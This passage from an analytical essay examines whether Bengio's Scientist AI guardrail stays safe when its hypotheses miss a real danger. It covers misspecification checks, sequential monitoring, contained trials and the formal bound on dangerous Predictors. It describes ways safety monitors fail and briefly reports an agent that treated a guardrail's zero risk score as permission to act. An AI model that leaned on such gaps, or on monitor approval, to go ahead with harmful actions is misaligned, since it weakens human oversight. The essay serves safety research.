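More recent methods have related limits. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) compares the ordinary posterior, which settles on a single "least bad" answer when the model is wrong, with an alternative that stays spread out. A large difference between the two is a warning, but it is harder to detect in models with many unknown quantities. The test in *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) missed cases where the data were only slightly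 contaminated.

### Detection rates for known flaws

Xu and colleagues compared several checks on 200 flawed statistical programs covering 14 kinds of error. The comparison is relevant to Scientist AI because its hypotheses may be programs.

| Check | Flaws detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation-based calibration alone | 5% | 5% |
| Posterior predictive checks alone | 56% | 0% |
| Both, plus standard sampler diagnostics | 62% | 2% |
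| The same, plus an automatic search for a better-fitting model | 78% | 2% |
| Diagnostics that include comparison with the correct program | 88% | 2% |

Simulation-based calibration did no better than chance because most of the programs were internally consistent and wrong only about the data. A guardrail that has missed the correct hypothesis can't reach the 88 percent figure. The rise from 62 to 78 percent suggests that checks work better when another source proposes rival hypotheses, even if none of them is exactly right.

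Vague models were harder to catch because almost any data fall within the wide range of outcomes they predict. Some errors also left the tested quantities nearly unchanged. The checks found only 26 percent of one such type of error, even when the correct program was available for comparison.

Xu and colleagues also asked nine language models to write statistical programs from neutral descriptions. Between 15 and 47 percent of the programs that ran were statistically wrong, and ordinary software tests caught none of them. Checks against data are therefore well worth running on hypotheses written by a language model. But these detection rates come from flaws that affect the data or the sampling, and for a rival such as H, the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate.

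### Monitoring new records

Operators could repeat a check after every treatment, but repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated runs of 200 fair coin flips and tested each run for bias at five points, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 percent per test. At least one test gave a false alarm in 16.5 percent of the runs.

A sequential test avoids this by accumulating evidence in a running total that starts at 1. After each treatment, the test multiplies the total by the probability that a rival prediction assigned to the result, divided by the probability that the guardrail assigned to it. If the rival prediction is "traces appear 30 percent of the time", the total changes as the odds of C against A do, tripling with each trace and shrinking by about a fifth with each clean result. As long as the guardrail's predictions are right, the total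 has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. This follows from Ville's inequality, which also underlies the main theorem for the guardrail. In the coin simulation, a test of this kind gave false alarms in 3.1 percent of the runs.

*Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) shows that this guarantee holds even if the operators check the total after every observation and choose later inputs based on earlier results. That suits a guardrail, because the agent's actions depend on what has already happened. Operators also don't need an explanation for the rival prediction, so they can test for extra traces without having thought of algae. If C is true, the total would typically reach 20 after about 20 treatments.

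However, the rival prediction has to be close to the truth. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives an example in which a coin lands heads 55 percent of the time and the rival prediction is 80 percent. The test fails to gather evidence against the original hypothesis, which is false. Similarly, if traces really appeared 15 percent of the time, the total for a 30 percent rival would tend to shrink.

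Operators can hedge by averaging over many rivals. *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems* (2026) uses such an average to detect errors of unknown form, provided at least one rival points in the right direction. The method needs new data that was not used to fit the model. Averaging also slows detection. With 100 equally weighted rivals, the right one has to reach 2,000 to bring the average to 20, which would take about 50 treatments instead of 20.

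Another approach is to monitor AI systems in use for unexpected changes in the distribution of their data. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does this while limiting false alarms. At the reservoir, it might detect that blooms had become much denser than in earlier seasons, possibly before any harm occurred, but the alarm would not indicate that density affects toxins.

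Monitoring small doses can't reveal H. H gives every result the same probability as A and B do, so a running total with H as the rival stays at exactly 1.

### What an alarm should trigger

All the guardrail's estimates assume that one of its hypotheses is true, and an alarm is evidence that none of them is. The guardrail should therefore stop relying on its low estimates for the affected actions, allow only a default action or actions with a long safe record, and search for new hypotheses rather than reweight A and B. Nobody has settled how to design this response. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026), which monitors whether mathematical safety guarantees for control systems still hold during operation, leaves protective measures and repairs after an alarm to future work.

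An alarm can guide the search for a missing hypothesis if it shows what the current hypotheses fail to explain. Xu and colleagues had language models repair flawed programs whose errors were visible only in the data. The models fixed 46 percent of the programs when told which feature of the data their program failed to reproduce, 36 percent when told only that the program might be wrong, and 27 percent when told that it had passed all the software tests. The uninformative test results made the models less likely to correct a real error. People could react similarly to a long series of passed checks on small doses.

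The new search may also stop too early. If 30 of 100 treatments leave traces, the version of A with a faulty sensor explains the total as well as C does. Adding that version would stop the alarm, but it would still predict that a full dose is safe. The operators should therefore test the sensor and keep searching for explanations that involve harm.

Not every alarm should stop the agent. Every hypothesis is somewhat wrong, so a long enough record will eventually set off an alarm about something unimportant, such as cloudiness. A guardrail that blocked every action after any alarm would therefore end up blocking the agent permanently. Operators could reserve the strongest response for alarms about quantities connected with harm, but they would have to know which quantities those are, and before anyone has thought of C, traces of toxin might look as unimportant as cloudiness.

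### Evidence before an irreversible action

An alarm can come in time only if the danger produces signs before it causes harm. Under H, the first unusual result is the poisoned water. Under C, small doses leave extra traces, but the evidence takes about 20 treatments to accumulate. If the agent proposes a full dose after five treatments, the guardrail will probably approve it before the alarm goes off. Monitoring therefore works best with a rule that delays unprecedented actions.

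A safe experiment can produce the missing evidence. Suppose the operators apply the full dose to samples of the dense bloom in closed tanks. If H is true and each test has an independent 0.60 chance of producing unsafe water, four tests have a 97 percent chance of revealing the danger, even if nobody has thought of H. If all four tests produce safe water, H's posterior falls from 0.25 to less than 0.01, and the complete list's estimate of harm falls from 0.15 to about 0.007, which is below the threshold.

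A guardrail that has missed H would be unlikely to suggest this experiment. The usual method is to choose an experiment for which the current hypotheses predict different outcomes. A and B both predict that the tank will almost certainly stay safe, so by that standard the operators would learn almost nothing from the test. Measuring how long the chemical lingers would look far more informative, because A and B predict different durations. Operators therefore need a separate rule, such as requiring a contained trial of any new action that would be hard to reverse, even when every hypothesis predicts the same result.

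The trial must also match the reservoir in the respects that matter. A tank without sediment would not reveal the danger under hypothesis F, in which rotting algae cause the sediment to release metals. A one-day test could miss toxins that take a week to appear. Some actions, such as publishing a secret, have no contained version.

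## Does the 2026 safety argument for Scientist AI cover missed hypotheses?

The remedies so far try to find a missing hypothesis, allow for it or notice its effects. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the formal safety case for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues instead argue that training is very unlikely to produce a system that underestimates harm in the way a disaster would require. They are mainly concerned with hidden goals, but a system that has missed hypothesis C also underestimates harm, even if it has no goals.

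### The Predictor and the Explainer

The core of the design is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a context and a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. Training pushes these probabilities towards the Bayesian posterior. The Predictor can answer a question directly or with help from a second network, the Explainer, which proposes statements that may bear on the question, such as "the chemical breaks down within days". The Predictor uses its own probabilities to randomly set each statement to true or false, then answers the question given those truth values. It repeats this many times and averages the answers.

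One rule in the design helps with C. When the Explainer explains a record of someone making a claim, it must include the truth of that claim among its statements. If a biologist wrote that some dying algae release toxins, the Predictor has to learn how probable that is. But the rule doesn't make the Explainer raise the claim again when the question is about this chemical in this reservoir.

The design also seems to contain a catch-all hypothesis, although Bengio and colleagues don't describe it that way. Suppose the Explainer proposes only A and B, and the Predictor gives them probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30. If the Predictor treats them as mutually exclusive, neither is true in 10 percent of the draws, and it has to estimate the risk for those draws directly. This works like a reserve of 0.10, so a risk estimate above 0.085 for those draws would again be enough to reject the chemical, even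 though the Explainer never proposed C. But if the Predictor learned its probabilities from explanations that included only A and B, it might give them 0.667 and 0.333, leaving no probability for other hypotheses.

### A guardrail based on the average

The guardrail compares the Predictor's estimated probability of harm if the system releases an output with its estimate if the system abstains. It converts each probability *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). If releasing the output raises the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more, the system withholds it. Bengio and colleagues define this rule for the Predictor's own answers. When the guardrail checks actions, it compares the proposed action with a cautious default action instead of with abstaining.

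For the reservoir, suppose that the risk of unsafe water is 0.002 under every hypothesis if the operators do nothing. A threshold of 1.62 then corresponds to a harm probability of about 0.01.

| Posterior of C | Average probability of harm | Rise in log-odds | Log-odds rule | Credible-set rule, α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0615 | 3.49 | Reject | Reject |
| 0.005 | 0.0047 | 0.85 | Approve | Reject |
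| C is missing | 0.0017 | 0 | Approve | Approve |

With a posterior of 0.005, C contributes 0.005 × 0.60 = 0.003 to the average, so the log-odds rule approves the chemical. The credible-set rule keeps C in the set because C's posterior is above the required 0.001, so it returns C's estimate of 0.60. Unlike the cautious rules in the 2024 oracle paper, the log-odds rule doesn't give extra influence to the most alarming plausible hypothesis, because it uses the posterior average.

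The log-odds rule also depends on the risk of doing nothing. If the bloom were already releasing toxins and the untreated water had a 0.05 chance of becoming unsafe, a risk of 0.0615 with treatment would raise the log-odds by only 0.22. The guardrail would approve the chemical, which might be reasonable if the town had no other options. Bengio and colleagues say that the threshold needs separate analysis when abstaining is risky.

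Comparing two estimates can fail to reveal a risk when a hypothesis is missing. If the Predictor has not learned any way the chemical could make the water unsafe, its estimates with and without the chemical will be nearly equal. The guardrail then finds no increase in risk and approves, even if the chemical is harmful.

### The bound on dangerous Predictors

The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm, over the whole deployment, by more than a limit the designers choose. The theorem uses the exact posterior to measure this increase.

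Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. At each loss level, some share of the Predictors that random initialization could produce is dangerous. Training may raise that share, and the theorem assumes a limit on how much. At any stage of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ (largest dangerous share at any loss level) × (largest factor by which training raises the share)

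The bound holds because the share after training is at most the product on the right at every loss level, and the overall probability is an average of these shares. If the largest share is 10⁻¹² and training raises it at most a thousandfold, the probability is at most 10⁻⁹. If the largest share is 0.02 and the factor is 100, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either quantity in practice.

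They expect the dangerous share to be small because the disasters they have in mind require many errors that fit together. They expect the factor to be small because training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers, a property they call consequence invariance. Without such a reward, training does not directly favor the rare Predictors that would cause a disaster.

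Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harm is severe damage to 100 initially healthy users, and it occurs only if the guardrail misjudges 100 important replies to each user. If 1 percent of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 errors is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this figure only as an illustration of scale.

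An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument, in which the Predictors at one loss level are points on a sphere around the exact posterior, with about one dimension for each question. If there are a million questions and 10,000 are about safety, then the safety questions account for, on average, 1 percent of the squared size of an error in a random direction. The chance that they account for at least 2 percent is at most about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰.

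### Errors with a shared cause

A missed hypothesis can produce thousands of matching errors without any plan to coordinate them. Suppose the chatbot's Predictor has missed the hypothesis that constant reassurance gradually isolates anxious people. It may then underestimate the danger of every reassuring reply. If each of 10,000 errors still has a 1 percent chance, but a tenth of that chance comes from one missed hypothesis that would cause them all, the chance of making all 10,000 is at least 0.1 percent.

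Bengio and colleagues can answer part of this objection directly, because the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. It uses the actual share of dangerous Predictors, so if a common gap makes that share 0.001, the inequality still holds. But the gap does weaken the argument that the share is tiny.

Their geometric argument has a similar condition. They warn that it can fail if harmful errors lie along "flat" directions, meaning changes to the Predictor that hardly affect the loss. Predictors with the same loss can differ greatly in such a direction. Missing a hypothesis is a change of this kind if it hardly affects the loss. Predictors with 2 percent of their squared error on safety questions could then be common.

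The limit on how much training raises the share of dangerous Predictors is also open to question. The GFlowNet results show that a network trained on its own samples can move away from a hard-to-reach mode even when nothing rewards it for causing harm. Many training runs might therefore miss the same hypothesis, because the same explanations are easy to find in each run. Consequence invariance removes one reason for training to favour dangerous Predictors, but not this one. The possibility of a shared miss is inferred from how such samplers behave, and nobody has measured the effect in a Scientist AI Predictor.

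One simple fault can cause many errors. For example, a network that has learned nothing and answers 0.5 to every question would approve every action if used as a guardrail for another AI, because the log-odds rule depends only on the difference between acting and abstaining, which would be zero. Bengio and colleagues note that starting all estimates near 0.5 guards against dangerous underestimates if those require a very low estimated probability of harm, but under the log-odds rule they don't. Such networks have high loss, so the dangerous share of networks at high loss levels could be large, and the theorem uses the largest share at any level. This objection is weaker when the system only releases its own answers, because an answer of 0.5 may do little harm.

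### What the training loss registers

The safety argument requires a loss that is zero only at the exact posterior, so a Predictor that puts the risk from the chemical at 0.0017 when the posterior puts it at 0.0615 would have a loss above zero. If the loss for one question were the KL divergence from the correct answer, it would be about 0.16 here.

But developers don't have the correct answer to compare with, so they would have to estimate the loss, perhaps by checking the Predictor's answers against one another. One such check is the law of total probability. With two rival explanations A and B that cover every case,

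P(harm) = P(A) × P(harm given A) + P(B) × P(harm given B)

If the Predictor gives A and B probabilities of 0.667 and 0.333, the right-hand side is about 0.0017. If its direct answer is also 0.0017, this check detects no error. Suppose instead the direct answer is 0.0615, because the network has learned from its training data that treating dense blooms is risky. That answer is correct, but the check detects a large inconsistency. Training could remove the inconsistency by making the Explainer find C, or by lowering the correct direct answer to 0.0017.

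In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested this kind of consistency in seven current language models, none of which had Scientist AI training. The questions required the model to infer something hidden, such as whether a news source was careful or which of three faults a machine had. In separate calls, each model gave a direct answer, the probability of each hidden state, and its answer assuming each state. For the two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answer differed by less than 2 percentage points on average from the answer calculated by combining the other responses.

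Larger inconsistencies went with larger errors in every model. When the gap between the direct and combined answers exceeded 0.5 in log-odds, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was at most 0.1. Consistency checks are therefore useful for finding bad answers. But the test supplied every hidden state, so no model could leave one out. A gap of zero also doesn't prove that an answer is right, because both answers can be wrong by the same amount.

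Combining the answers for each state did not always help either. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was inconsistent, its combined answer was closer to the truth than its direct answer 64 percent of the time. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the combined answers had larger average errors than the direct ones. A guardrail could keep both answers and act on the higher estimate of harm, which would protect it whenever the direct answer reflected a danger that was missing from the Explainer's output.

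### A checker can't judge what nobody proposes

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the design as a generator that can propose anything and an estimator that judges the proposals neutrally. They compare this to proof systems, in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks arguments from a powerful, untrusted prover. If the generator proposes a misleading argument, the estimator can give it a low probability.

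The comparison with proof systems works less well for omissions. A verifier accepts a claim only after checking a valid proof, so a prover can't get a false claim accepted by staying silent. A guardrail that approves an action unless some explanation predicts harm has the opposite default, so it approves the action if C is never mentioned. Designers could reverse the default for serious risks by requiring a convincing argument that the action is safe. But the estimator would still have to identify "the chemical breaks down quickly" as an incomplete argument.

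Honesty doesn't solve this problem. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie, so people can trust it when it expresses high confidence. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) But a Predictor that missed C and put the risk at 0.0017 would be wrong despite being honest and highly confident.

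### Caution, coverage and margins

Bengio and colleagues include several safeguards against overconfidence, one of which is *epistemic caution*. For a chosen level such as 0.05, the Predictor fails if it gives a probability below half that level, 0.025, when the posterior is above 0.05. It also fails if it gives a probability above 0.975 when the posterior is below 0.95. For example, a Predictor that gives 0.0017 when the posterior is 0.0615 fails. Bengio and colleagues prove that the share of such failures among the questions people actually ask approaches zero as training continues.

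That proof assumes the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior for nearly all of those questions. A sampler that never finds C might prevent this convergence. The guarantee also allows rare failures after any finite amount of training. If one question in 10,000 produced a failure and an agent proposed 10,000 actions a day, the guardrail would fail about once a day.

Another safeguard, *semantic coverage*, requires that the Predictor not confidently rule out the intended reading of a statement unless the data prove that reading wrong. For example, if "unsafe water" could mean water with bacteria or water with any dangerous substance, the Predictor should remain uncertain between the two. If it settled on bacteria, it might correctly predict toxins and still report no harm. Bengio and colleagues assume that enough data and computing will produce this coverage, and suggest testing it with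 paraphrases, translations and contradictions. But a Predictor could interpret "unsafe water" correctly and still have no hypothesis that includes the algae.

The design also requires questions about harm to have a non-negligible weight in training. This helps because developers can include the question "Would this chemical make the water unsafe?" without having thought of C. But the weight multiplies the loss on that question, so a larger weight doesn't help if the estimated loss is zero.

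Finally, the operators can add a safety margin for the Predictor's error and make the system abstain when uncertainty is large. Protecting against the loss of C would take a fixed margin of about 0.06, which would block every action, as a large reserve does. A margin that varied with the estimated error could be smaller for most actions, but Bengio and colleagues leave developing an estimator of that error to future work.

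### What the argument leaves out

In their safety argument, Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. When LawZero released the paper, it also said that the argument does not by itself cover one-off honest mistakes. Approving the reservoir chemical would be such a mistake, since it takes only one wrong estimate and the argument is meant for harms that need many errors or very large ones.

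The chatbot example is harder to classify because one missed hypothesis causes thousands of errors that are honest but all in the same direction. The formal definition of a dangerous Predictor doesn't mention intentions, so it would include this Predictor if the posterior predicted enough harm. The informal argument that dangerous Predictors are rare was not designed for errors that share an innocent cause.

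The paper also leaves open whether the posterior accounts for the relevant dangers, even though the theorem uses the posterior to measure harm. If C has a posterior of 0.10 and the Predictor misses it, approving the chemical raises the log-odds of harm by 3.49. This exceeds the limit of 1 for the whole deployment, so the Predictor counts as dangerous. If C has a prior of zero, the posterior risk is also 0.0017, and a Predictor that approves the chemical counts as safe. The 2024 theorems instead bound the probability of harm under the true hypothesis, although they assume that it is on the list.

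Even a perfect copy of the posterior is safe only if using it behind the guardrail would keep the total risk within the limit. Bengio and colleagues say that designers must check or assume this for each deployment, because small risks from separate approvals can add up, as they did in the exploding-lever game.

The paper also offers a simpler result for readers who doubt the limit on training. With unlimited computing power, the Predictor converges on the posterior and inherits whatever safety the posterior's guardrail has. Like Bengio's earlier argument about growing computing power, this result doesn't show how much would be enough.

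### Criticism and tests

Published criticism has mostly addressed the broader Scientist AI proposal. The forum post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a system can't learn the correct causal model from data unless it takes actions or makes causal assumptions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes generally come before their effects. The 2026 paper makes that assumption and also assumes that the same mechanisms govern the past and the future.

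These assumptions don't separate A from H, the version of C that makes the same predictions as A about small doses. Only a new kind of observation could separate them, and the Predictor doesn't run experiments. Fornasiere and colleagues say that when two theories fit the past equally well, Scientist AI averages over both without trying to resolve the uncertainty. If A and H each had a posterior of 0.50, the average risk from a full dose would be about 0.30, and the guardrail would block the dose. So the lack of experiments doesn't make the guardrail unsafe as long as it has both hypotheses. If it has missed H, it depends on someone else to run a trial such as the closed-tank test.

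A false low estimate might also weaken other protections. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends supplementing the Predictor with varied controls that are at least partly independent of it. But *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an agent that treated a forecast from a different predictive guardrail, SafePred, as permission to act. The agent was handling an appeal to restore a video, and SafePred gave its planned action a risk score of zero. The agent concluded that all the procedural conditions were met and went ahead with its plan. If the controls include an agent's own checks, a missed hypothesis could disable those checks too.

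In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that they were building the system step by step and testing each component at increasing scales. By early December, LawZero didn't appear to have published any measurement of the theorem's two quantities. The 2026 paper proposes a way to test the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare. Developers would train many Predictors from different random starting points, group them by loss, and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, but the test could not prove it.

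The same method could test for shared gaps. Developers could choose a hazard that they understand but the training data never state outright, train 20 Predictors, and ask each about an action that triggers the hazard. If 12 of the 20 approved the action, the developers would know this error is common and that calculations that assume independent errors don't apply to it.
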